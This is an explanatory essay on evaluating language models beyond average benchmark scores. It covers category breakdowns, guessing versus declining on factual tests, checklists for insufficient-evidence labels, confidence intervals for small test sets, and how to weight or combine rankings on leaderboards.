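*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also ranks 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English questions. For each way of grouping the questions into categories, the table compares each model's best and worst rank. For models whose overall accuracies are within five points of each other, it also gives the average size of the gap between them across categories.

| Questions grouped by | Places between a model's best and worst rank (median) | Average gap between near-tied models (median) |
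|---|---|---|
| Subject | 5 | 4.7 points |
| Skill | 3 | 5.0 points |
| Cultural specificity | 2 | 4.5 points |

The near-tied pairs had a median difference of 1.2 points in overall accuracy, but their average gap by subject was nearly four times as large. If one model were ahead in every subject, the two figures would be about the same, so in a typical pair each model must be ahead in some subjects.

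Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) ranked in a different order on science than on art and sports. The two subjects agreed on the rest, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on only about half. The choice of questions can still affect a practical decision. BenchHub selected questions to suit an English legal chatbot that needs advanced reasoning, and Qwen3-30B moved ahead of the larger Qwen3-Next-80B, which had led the general test. For a Korean guide to traditional arts, one model came first on both the general test and the selected questions, and the order changed only further down the list.

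Some published reversals are too small to mean anything. Uzunoğlu and colleagues broke down MMLU's college physics questions by topic for five sizes of Qwen3. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.8% overall and the 14-billion-parameter model 69.6%, but the smaller model did better on special relativity (71.4% to 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% to 66.7%). Only 14 of the 102 questions are on special relativity and six on electromagnetism, so the smaller model led by two questions on the first topic and one on the second.

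Comparing every pair of the five models on each of the seven physics topics gives 70 comparisons, eight of which go against the overall order. Six of those eight each depend on a single question. The largest reversal is on quantum mechanics, where the smallest model got 13 of 23 questions right and the next smallest got 8. But the smallest model's overall score of 24.5% is about what guessing among four options would get, so its quantum mechanics result is no reason to choose it for physics.

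A composite index can hide larger differences, because each of its components is a whole test. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, 53, on its Intelligence Index. Astra led by 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks on a computer's command line. It also led on tests of business workflows and professional documents, so Fable must have scored higher on other tests in the index. Someone choosing a model for command-line work would have good reason to use the Terminal-Bench scores instead of the overall index.

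### What a model fails at

Factual questions also have three possible outcomes, since a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline. Every question has an answer, so declining is never correct, but it usually does less harm than a confident error. Accuracy counts both as failures, just as HANS counted contradiction and neutral as one label.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge that reports these outcomes separately. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also has a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

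$$\text{guessing rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

In late October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The firm reports an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 for Fable, and a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11% for Gemini. The other figures for these two models follow from the definitions and are approximate.

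| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| A model that always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

In every hundred questions, Fable gives about nine more right answers than Gemini, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better model if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Otherwise, Gemini is better. The net score gives equal weight to the harm and the good.

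The bottom row shows why guessing rate alone isn't enough to rank models. The rates also cover different questions for each model, because they include only the ones it failed to answer correctly. For a model that knows a lot, these questions are mostly obscure, which may make it harder or easier for the model to recognize that it doesn't know the answers.

Models with similar accuracy can guess at very different rates. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was four points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its guessing rate was 51% against Sol's 92%. If their accuracies were 54% and 50%, for example, Astra would give 23 wrong answers per hundred questions and Sol 46. A highly accurate model can also guess often. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and a guessing rate of about 69%.

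AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers. In retrieval-based question answering, a search system first gives the model some text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) splits the results by whether that text has enough information to answer the question. Large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did very well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often gave a wrong answer or declined even when the text was sufficient.

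Better search would help the large models, since many of their errors come from missing information. The smaller models also need to make better use of the text they already have. The overall error rate doesn't show how many errors come from missing information and how many from poor use of the text.

Insufficient text isn't quite the same as NEI. A model may already know the answer or get a useful hint from the text, so declining is not always the best response. Joren and colleagues therefore used a method that decides when to answer by combining a judgement of whether the text is sufficient with the model's own confidence. Among the questions that models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%.

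AbstentionBench separates the reasons why a question has no good answer. The question may rest on a false premise, omit necessary details, have no known answer, call for a subjective opinion or depend on outdated information. Post-training generally helps models decline to answer, but a developer without this breakdown would miss the exception for questions that the context leaves underspecified.

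### Whether a gain is real

A model's average score can rise even if it got worse on one part of a test, as long as it improved enough on another. GPT-6 Astra scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37% | 56% | +19 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 54% | 62% | +8 |
| DeepSWE | 72% | 68% | −4 |

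(Both models worked inside a coding tool here, which is probably why Astra's Terminal-Bench score differs from the 59% above.) The gain is real, but most of it comes from a single test. A team whose work resembles DeepSWE might get slightly worse results by switching, if the four-point difference is more than noise.

An average can also almost hide an improvement. Uzunoğlu and colleagues followed two OLMo 2 models through training and found that accuracy improved only slightly, while Harmony fell at first and then rose steadily as the models' performance became more even across the benchmarks. By contrast, Qwen3 8B scored higher than Qwen3 4B on an instruction-following test (80.1% against 76.3%), but its Harmony was slightly lower (0.799 against 0.818). These scores are rough, so the lower Harmony is little reason to doubt the gain.

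Scores can also change because the questions change, as model A's score did when the share of easy examples changed. When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell. The firm warns that the drop reflects the new question set, not a decline in the models. GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate of 51% dates from September, before this change, so it can't be compared directly with Gemini 4 Carbon's 11%.

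A better score on one group may also come from a lucky training run rather than a better method. The 100 BERT runs scored almost the same on MNLI but anywhere from 0% to 66% on subject–object swaps.

### Where a breakdown changes little

The ranking of models on BoolQ also changed little from subject to subject. Uzunoğlu and colleagues sorted the questions into ten subjects and tested the same five sizes of Qwen3. The largest model was best or tied for best in all ten. Its scores ranged from 86.1% to 93.6%, and its overall score of 89.3% is a fair summary of them. Of the 100 comparisons between two models on one subject, only three went against the overall order. All three were between the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, which were 1.6 points apart overall. MMLU's college biology questions gave a similar result, with one reversal in 30 comparisons.

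We should expect this from models of the same family that differ mainly in size. The larger ones tend to be better at nearly everything, so changing the mix of test examples rarely reverses their order.

Another breakdown of AA-Omniscience compares its public questions with its private ones. Developers could have trained on the public questions, which would make their models look more knowledgeable than they are. Across 86 models, the two sets of net scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. The breakdown changed no conclusion, but it makes widespread training on the public questions unlikely. A single model could still have trained on them without noticeably changing the average.

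Even a large gap may not affect a decision. Fable 5.1's higher guessing rate matters little to someone who checks every answer before using it, because a wrong answer wastes only the time spent checking it.

### Why published examples overstate the problem

Researchers have more reason to publish a breakdown that overturns a conclusion than one that confirms it. Some of the most dramatic results also come from tests designed to produce them. McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS to catch three shortcuts, and Qiu and colleagues included placeholders as an extreme case. These experiments show that an average can hide a complete failure, but not how common such failures are.

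Selection also occurs within papers, in the choice of which subjects to compare. *The Flaw of Averages* contrasts physics with biology because their Harmony scores differ. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* highlights the reversals between science and art and sports, one of fifteen possible pairs of subjects. Reversals are probably more common in that pair than in most.

Chance causes further reversals, especially in small groups. If two models each have a true accuracy of 60% and make their errors independently, their scores on 14 questions will differ by about 15 points on average. Splitting a benchmark into dozens of such groups will therefore produce many apparent strengths and weaknesses by chance.

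Ranks also exaggerate differences. A model can drop five places among 15 by losing two points where scores are close together. BenchHub compared rankings under different sampling methods and found statistically significant changes in 53.3% of its English comparisons, but it simulated each method 100 times, so even a small shift could be significant. These results show that the mix of test examples has some effect on a model's typical rank, but not that the effect would change anyone's choice of model.

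Other biases make breakdowns seem to change the conclusion less often than they do. If a benchmark publishes only an average, readers can't tell whether a group is failing, and a single score for a broad subject can hide failures within it. Labelling errors, such as filing a science question under art, also make categories look more alike than they are. Because these failures and differences are hidden, it is hard to say how far these biases offset the selection of striking examples.

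Neither *The Flaw of Averages* nor *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* sampled benchmarks at random, but their counts give a rough idea of how often rankings change. Within the Qwen3 family, 3% of comparisons on BoolQ and 11% on college physics reversed the overall order, and most of the physics reversals came from a difference of one question. Among 15 models from several families, almost 30% of pairs changed order between two very different subjects. This figure is higher partly because the rankings on two subjects usually differ more from each other than either does from a ranking based on an average that includes both.

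## What a report broken down by construction contains

Real benchmarks rarely build all their NEI examples in one way, so Qiu and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on three mixtures of construction families. The easy mixture combines placeholders, random passages and position-biased sentences, the hard mixture combines BM25 near-misses and cited passages, and the balanced mixture includes all five. A stratified report on the three models could look like this. Scores are averages over five seeds, and all except those in the bottom row are NEI-F1.

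| Test family (number of NEI examples) | Easy mixture | Hard mixture | Balanced mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder (61) | 0.989 | 0.754 | 0.903 |
| Position-biased (61) | 0.989 | 0.729 | 0.903 |
| Random irrelevant (61) | 0.960 | 0.694 | 0.901 |
| BM25 near-miss (61) | 0.379 | 0.662 | 0.802 |
| Cited non-rationale (61) | 0.273 | 0.652 | 0.803 |
| Average of the five families | 0.718 | 0.698 | 0.862 |
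| Worst family | 0.273 | 0.652 | 0.802 |
| Recall on human-checked hard NEI (54) | 0.178 | 0.770 | 0.915 |

The easy mixture has a slightly better average than the hard mixture, but it missed 82% of the human-checked hard examples, while the hard mixture missed 23%. Averaging over families can therefore hide the failures that a breakdown is supposed to show.

The average favors the easy mixture because three of the five families are easy. Two of those three, placeholders and position-biased sentences, are also nearly the same test for these models, whose scores on them never differ by more than 0.025. Without the position-biased family, the hard mixture has the higher average, 0.69 against 0.65. Adding a near-copy of a family hardly changes the worst-family score, because that score is a minimum.

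The model trained on the balanced mixture has the best average, worst-family score and recall, but the comparison favors it. It is the only one of the three models trained on every family in the test. It probably also had more training examples, since its mixture combines five training sets and the others combine two or three. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on mixtures of equal size, the balanced version did slightly worse than the hard one on hard examples. Even the balanced DeBERTa scores ten points lower on the hard families than on the easy ones.

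### The six-item checklist

Qiu and colleagues propose a checklist for any benchmark with an insufficient-evidence label. A report should include:

1. The construction family of every NEI example. They also suggest storing the source document, the search method and rank, the sentence's position, and a group number that keeps all versions of a claim on the same side of the split between training and test data.
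2. An audit of surface cues such as evidence length and word overlap, by label and by family. Anyone reading the table above should know, for instance, that the placeholders are two tokens long.
3. Which hard examples people have checked, with confidence intervals if there are few of them. In the table, only the bottom row is fully checked.
4. The score on each family and on the worst family, next to any overall score.
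5. How often the model labels NEI examples SUPPORT and how often REFUTE. For the three mixtures, Qiu and colleagues give only recall, so readers can't tell whether the easy mixture mostly endorsed unproven claims or mostly rejected them.
6. The model and how it was trained. Qwen recognized hard NEI well when prompted but almost never after fine-tuning on placeholders, so a score for one version is no guide to the other.

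Under their detailed rules, a report should also give the share of examples that have a usable prediction. This matters for language models, which don't always return a valid label. When a model returns valid answers on 40 of 54 examples and all 40 are right, its recall is 100% if the evaluator drops the missing answers and 74% if the evaluator counts them as errors.

The share of SUPPORT and REFUTE examples that the model wrongly labels NEI would also be useful. Without it, a model that answers NEI to everything would look good on every NEI family.

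### Recall or F1 for a single family

A family's F1, unlike its recall, also depends on the SUPPORT and REFUTE examples in the same test. If a family has $n$ examples and the model has recall $R$ on them, and it wrongly labels $E$ SUPPORT and REFUTE examples NEI, then

$$F1=\frac{2nR}{nR+n+E}$$

The same recall can therefore produce quite different F1 scores:

| NEI examples in the family | SUPPORT and REFUTE examples labelled NEI | Recall | F1 |
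|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

In the middle row, the evaluator tested the family with half as many SUPPORT and REFUTE examples. In the bottom row, the only change is that the family is larger. F1 scores for different families are comparable only if every family has the same number of examples and is tested with the same SUPPORT and REFUTE examples, as in the SciFact tests.

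Even then, different errors can produce the same F1. The hard mixture scored 0.754 on placeholders. A model would get about this score if it recognized all 61 placeholders but also answered NEI for 40 of the 116 claims that the evidence settles, or if it found only 37 of the placeholders and never answered NEI wrongly. A developer would fix these two models differently. Recall on each family, together with one figure for wrong NEI answers on the shared examples, would distinguish them.

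Macro-F1 is meaningless on a set where every example is NEI, such as the 54 checked ones. The set has no true SUPPORT or REFUTE examples, so recall on those labels is undefined (zero divided by zero). Precision on NEI is 100% for any model that gives that answer at least once. The macro-F1 score then depends on how the software handles undefined values. If it leaves out labels that appear in neither the true labels nor the predictions, a model with 54 correct answers gets a macro-F1 of 1. If the model answers SUPPORT just once, that label enters the average with an F1 of zero, and macro-F1 falls to 0.495. Qiu and colleagues therefore rule out macro-F1 for such sets and report recall and the two error rates.

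### What 54 examples can establish

The model that Qiu and colleagues trained only on placeholders got none of the 54 checked examples right. Its true recall, meaning its recall on an unlimited supply of similar examples, could still be above zero. If the true recall is $p$, the chance of missing all 54 is $(1-p)^{54}$. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

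$$(1-p)^{54}=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.025^{1/54}\approx 0.066$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true recall of up to 6.6%. This figure is the upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly.

The more familiar formula for a margin of error breaks down here. For an observed recall $\hat p$ on $n$ examples it is

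$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

and at a recall of zero it gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. Bootstrapping, which redraws the examples many times and recalculates the score, has the same defect, since redrawing 54 failures always gives 54 failures.

When recall is not close to 0 or 1, the usual formula is good enough for planning. The table shows how much one can conclude from different numbers of examples.

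| Examples | Margin if recall is 0.8 | Upper limit on recall if none are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points | 31% |
| 20 | ±18 points | 17% |
| 54 | ±11 points | 6.6% |
| 61 | ±10 points | 5.9% |
| 246 | ±5 points | 1.5% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples. The 61 examples per family in the SciFact tests are enough to tell a recall of 0 from one of 0.7, but too few to rank models that are a few points apart.

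Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests to see how often different intervals contain the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The formula can also give impossible values, such as an interval from 55% to 105% for 8 right answers out of 10. The Wilson interval, a corrected version that standard software includes, runs from 49% to 94%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one over Clopper–Pearson intervals, which tend to be wider than necessary. For 0 out of 54, the choice hardly matters, since all three have an upper end between 6.4% and 6.7%.

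These formulas don't apply directly to F1 because it isn't an average of right and wrong answers. Bowyer and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods for scores like F1.

They also warn about clustered examples, such as several questions on one passage. Ten NEI examples built from the same abstract carry less information than ten from different abstracts, so the margins above would be too narrow. Repeated training runs don't help, because five seeds tested on 54 examples produce 270 predictions on the same 54 examples.

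Comparing two models on the same examples can measure the gap between them more precisely than their separate margins suggest. Suppose one model recognizes 43 of 61 examples and another recognizes 49. Treating the results as unrelated samples gives the ten-point gap a margin of about ±15 points. But if the models give different results on only eight of the examples, the margin is about ±9 points. This calculation requires both models' predictions for each example, which is a good reason to release them along with the scores.

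Before calculating an interval, an evaluator has to decide what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. The intervals in this section are for the wider population, which is usually what somebody choosing a fact-checking model cares about.

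### Many families mean many comparisons

The more families a report covers, the more likely it is that at least one result will look striking by chance. If the families don't overlap, the probability that at least one 95% interval misses the true value is 23% with five families and 64% with twenty. Using 99% intervals for five families keeps this probability at about 5%. For a family with 61 examples and a recall of 0.8, that widens the margin from ±10 to ±13 points.

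Chance alone tends to push the worst-family score below the model's true recall. With five families of 61 examples each and a true recall of 0.8 on every family, the effect is about six points. It grows with more families or smaller ones, so worst-family scores from benchmarks of different sizes aren't comparable. One remedy is to identify the worst family using half of the examples and measure the model's recall on that family using the other half.

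Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they test whether a drug works equally well in different groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes trials with 10 to 30 subgroups chosen in advance, where each estimate is imprecise and readers tend to make too much of the extreme ones. It compares methods that borrow information across subgroups. In a simple version, the estimate for a family is a compromise between its own recall $\hat R_f$ and the average over all families $\bar R$:

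$$\lambda_f\hat R_f+(1-\lambda_f)\bar R \qquad\text{with}\qquad \lambda_f=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_f^2}$$

Here $s_f$ is the standard error of the family's recall, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true recall across families. If both are about 5 points, $\lambda_f$ is about one half, and a family with an observed recall of 0.68 when the average is 0.80 would get an estimate of 0.74. If $\tau$ is 30 points instead, the family's estimate stays close to 0.68.

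*SureMap* (2024) applies the idea to AI systems evaluated group by group, and uses the data to set the amount of pooling. It did at least as well as strong existing methods and sometimes much better, especially when groups combined several sensitive attributes. NIST's mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question, also share information and can give narrower intervals, but NIST notes that they need more assumptions than a plain average.

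Pooling assumes that construction families have something in common, which may not be true. Suppose true recall appears to vary by only 5 points across most families, and the model gets all five examples in a new family wrong. The formula would estimate the new family's recall at about 0.74, which could hide a complete failure. A report that uses pooled estimates should include the raw counts beside them.

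### Choosing the families

Qiu and colleagues recommend building families of test examples that resemble the insufficient evidence a system's own search returns. In scientific fact-checking, these are mostly related abstracts that don't settle the claim. For claims that combine several facts, they are evidence with one of the facts missing. The paper recommends including at least one family with an obvious shortcut, such as placeholders, and one hard family that people have checked. The shortcut family serves as a control. A high score on it doesn't show that a model can judge evidence, but a large gap between its score and the hard family's is a warning sign.

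A team can get this wrong even when it works closely with its users. In *Coverage Not Averages*, a post on the same research, Klearman, Revutchi and Garg (2026) describe building a document search system for a customer. They wrote the test questions with the customer and improved the system until it did very well on them, but people asked other kinds of questions when they started to use it.

*Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for gaps in a test's coverage before anyone uses the system. The method uses a language model to extract the people, concepts and methods in each document, then groups related ones into clusters. Applied to NFCorpus, a public test of medical search, it produced 326 clusters. Almost half of them have no test questions, and 26 contain 17.3% of the documents but get only 1.1% of the questions. On new questions written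 for the untested clusters, the search methods scored 0.80 to 0.87 on cancer cell lines but only 0.34 to 0.48 on statistical methods. The scores are nDCG, which measures from 0 to 1 how near the top of the list the relevant documents appear.

Klearman and colleagues require that the groups not depend on the system under test and that people be able to understand what each group contains. Construction families meet both conditions if researchers record them in advance.

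The cluster results partly support the objection that any such division is arbitrary. Average scores per cluster ranged from 0.44 to 0.63 with 155 clusters, and from 0.40 to 0.86 with 669. The search system was the same, so the wider range came only from dividing the questions more finely, and some of it is probably noise from small clusters. The clusters also explain little of the variation between individual questions. For one search method on NFCorpus, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.31 overall and 0.29 within clusters, so clusters account for about an eighth of the variance.

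An overall score also depends on arbitrary choices. Someone decided how many examples of each kind to include, and that decision affects the average without being visible in it. Construction families have firmer boundaries than topic clusters, because an example either contains a placeholder or a search result or it doesn't. Choosing which families to include is harder, and the near-duplicates in the sample report are a reason to prefer a few clearly different ones.

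### Weighting the families

Once recall on each family is known, the only thing missing for a realistic average is the share of each family in use. Klearman and colleagues give a formula for the error that a wrong mix causes. If $\hat w_f$ is a family's share of the test and $w_f$ its share in use, the test overestimates recall by

$$\sum_f(\hat w_f-w_f)R_f$$

If the easy mixture has a recall of 1 on easy examples and 0.178 on hard ones, its recall is 0.67 on a test where 60% of the NEI examples are easy. If only 20% are easy in use, its recall there is 0.34, so the test overstates it by 0.33. A family missing from the test has $\hat w_f=0$, and adding more examples of the other families doesn't reduce the error.

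A team with a working system can estimate the mix by sampling real cases in which the evidence was insufficient. Nobody constructed those cases, so annotators have to judge which family each one resembles. In the audit of hard NEI, the annotators usually agreed on whether an example was hard but often disagreed about its subtype. The team can therefore realistically estimate the share of hard cases, but not a separate weight for each subtype.

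When the mix is a guess, it helps to find the point at which the decision would change. We can average each model's scores separately over the easy and hard families and then vary the weight on the hard ones. (A weighted average of F1 scores isn't exactly the F1 on a mixed test, so this is approximate.)

| | Average on easy families | Average on hard families |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mixture | 0.979 | 0.326 |
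| Hard mixture | 0.726 | 0.657 |
| Balanced mixture | 0.902 | 0.803 |

The hard mixture scores higher than the easy one when hard families get more than 43% of the weight, and the balanced mixture does so above 14%. If a team samples 100 real cases and finds that 40 are hard, the hard share is about 40%, give or take ten points. That estimate is precise enough to prefer the balanced mixture to the easy one, but not to choose between the easy and hard mixtures. The weights can also account for harm, for instance by counting a family double if mistakes on it are twice as harmful.

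If nothing is known about the mix of families in use, Klearman and colleagues recommend treating the separate results as the main finding. The recall on the worst family is then a lower bound on recall for any mix of the tested families, because a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest component. This bound can be far too pessimistic if the worst family hardly ever occurs in use, so families that serve only as controls shouldn't count towards it.

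Weights can decide which of two systems wins. Klearman and colleagues compared two commercial models that convert text into numbers for searching, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, on 1,000 resampled versions of the NFCorpus questions. OpenAI's model won 32.2% of the time when every question counted equally and 63.3% when every cluster counted equally. Neither model won nearly every time under either weighting, so the two are nearly tied.

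### The case for a single score

Someone who needs a model can usually deploy only one, so they eventually have to turn all the results into a ranking. The benchmark's makers know the data best, and if they don't rank the models, each reader will do it privately and perhaps badly. A fixed ranking formula also limits cherry-picking, because a developer with twenty scores to choose from can nearly always advertise one on which its model leads.

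Averages are also more precise. Combining five families of 61 examples gives 305 examples, which reduces the margin of error at a recall of 0.8 from ±10 points to about ±4.5. A buyer who compares models family by family may be choosing based on noise. In many comparisons the breakdown would change nothing. With the Qwen3 models on BoolQ, for example, only 3% of comparisons by subject went against the overall order. And if a buyer knows the mix and the harm of each error, the correctly weighted average is what they should care about.

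These are good reasons to publish an overall score, but not to leave out the breakdown. A leaderboard can sort by the overall score and still show the other columns. Its rules can also bar a model from first place if the model's score on its worst family of test examples falls below a stated minimum.

*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) combines rankings instead of averaging scores, because when tasks use different scales, the task with the largest numbers dominates the average. The paper treats each task as a voter that ranks the systems. The ideal result, called the Kemeny consensus, is the ranking that disagrees with the voters' rankings on the fewest pairs of systems, totaled across all voters. Finding it can take impractically long, so the paper approximates it with the Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks and puts the lowest total first.

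To test how easily bad data could upset each method, researchers simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some tasks. Reversing two to five tasks was enough to make the average put more than three-quarters of all pairs in the wrong order. A two-stage Borda count, which first combines rankings within each task, withstood the reversal of about half the tasks. On three real leaderboards, the Borda count and the average agreed on the best system and on most of the order, with rank correlations from 0.82 to 0.92. Some systems moved further, such as one on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, that ranked third by average score and sixth by Borda count.

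We can apply both ranking methods to the three training mixtures. The easy mixture ranks first on three families and last on two. The balanced mixture ranks second on three and first on two.

| | Ranks on the five families | Sum of ranks | Borda count | Kemeny consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced mixture | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 1st | 2nd |
| Easy mixture | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 9 | 2nd | 1st |
| Hard mixture | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 13 | 3rd | 3rd |

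The Kemeny consensus ranks the easy mixture first because that mixture beats each rival on a majority of the families, even though it misses most of the hard examples. Ranks also ignore the size of a gap, so the easy mixture's lead of 0.09 on placeholders counts as much as its deficit of 0.42 on BM25 near-misses. Combining ranks solves the problem of different scales, but these five tests all use the same metric, and combining their ranks doesn't correct for having too many easy families.

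When users want a single number, it is better to let them set the weights. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and choose the better one. About 30% of the prompts concern programming and AI. The models' ranking on data processing had a correlation of only 0.60 with their overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

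One interface lets users choose categories, weight them and see the ranking change. Ten people with experience of AI models tried it during 45-minute interviews. One evaluated models for teaching mathematics and left out topics too advanced for the intended students. Another saw that a model had a 100% win rate in one category but discounted the figure because it was based on so few votes. The interface still produces a single ranking, but it reflects the user's priorities rather than the mix of prompts people happened to submit.

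Jung and colleagues caution that users may choose weights poorly because their aims are narrow or they don't understand the task well. A user could also adjust the weights until a favoured model wins. Default weights with a published justification would help, as would fixing the weights before looking at the ranking. A few experienced people in the study found the interface useful, but the researchers didn't measure whether they chose better models.

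For NEI, a leaderboard would need only one slider, for the share of hard cases, to show where the ranking of the three mixtures changes.

### Training for the published families

Once developers know the families, they can train on them. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT's score on HANS rose from 55% to 100% after it was trained on sentences from the same templates. All five tests of the balanced mixture also use families included in its training, so part of its success may come from recognizing how those particular families look.

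Scores on families outside a model's training data are more informative. The easy mixture averages 0.326 on the two hard families it never saw, while the hard mixture averages 0.726 on the three easy families it never saw. A benchmark can keep providing such scores by holding back one family or building a new one for each edition. Keeping only the examples secret isn't enough, because a developer who knows the building rule can produce thousands more.

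Training on the published families makes a model more useful if it learns them all and they cover the kinds of insufficient evidence that occur in use. The harm comes from treating its score as evidence about untested families, so the checklist includes the training data along with the result.

### The cost of human checking

Expert labels can be very expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2 million for CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students annotated and lawyers reviewed. Checking hard NEI is a smaller job, but many candidates don't end up being used. In the audit by Qiu and colleagues, 195 of the 250 candidates proved to be hard NEI, and only 54 of those ended up in the test data.

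Most of that last drop is avoidable. The model test did not include the other 141 hard examples because they fell outside its held-out split. At the same rates, a team that needs 246 hard examples for a margin of ±5 points would have to check about 1,140 candidates, or about 315 if it reserved all the checked claims for testing.

Language models could reduce the work further, but they may make the same mistakes as the models under test. Qiu and colleagues used language models only as a secondary aid. Klearman and colleagues, who relied on a language model to write and verify their new questions, list this as a limitation of their study.

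The number of examples a team needs to check depends on the claim. Ranking two good models takes hundreds, but detecting a complete failure takes very few. If a model gets none of ten randomly chosen examples from a hard family right, its recall on that family is very unlikely to be above 31%.
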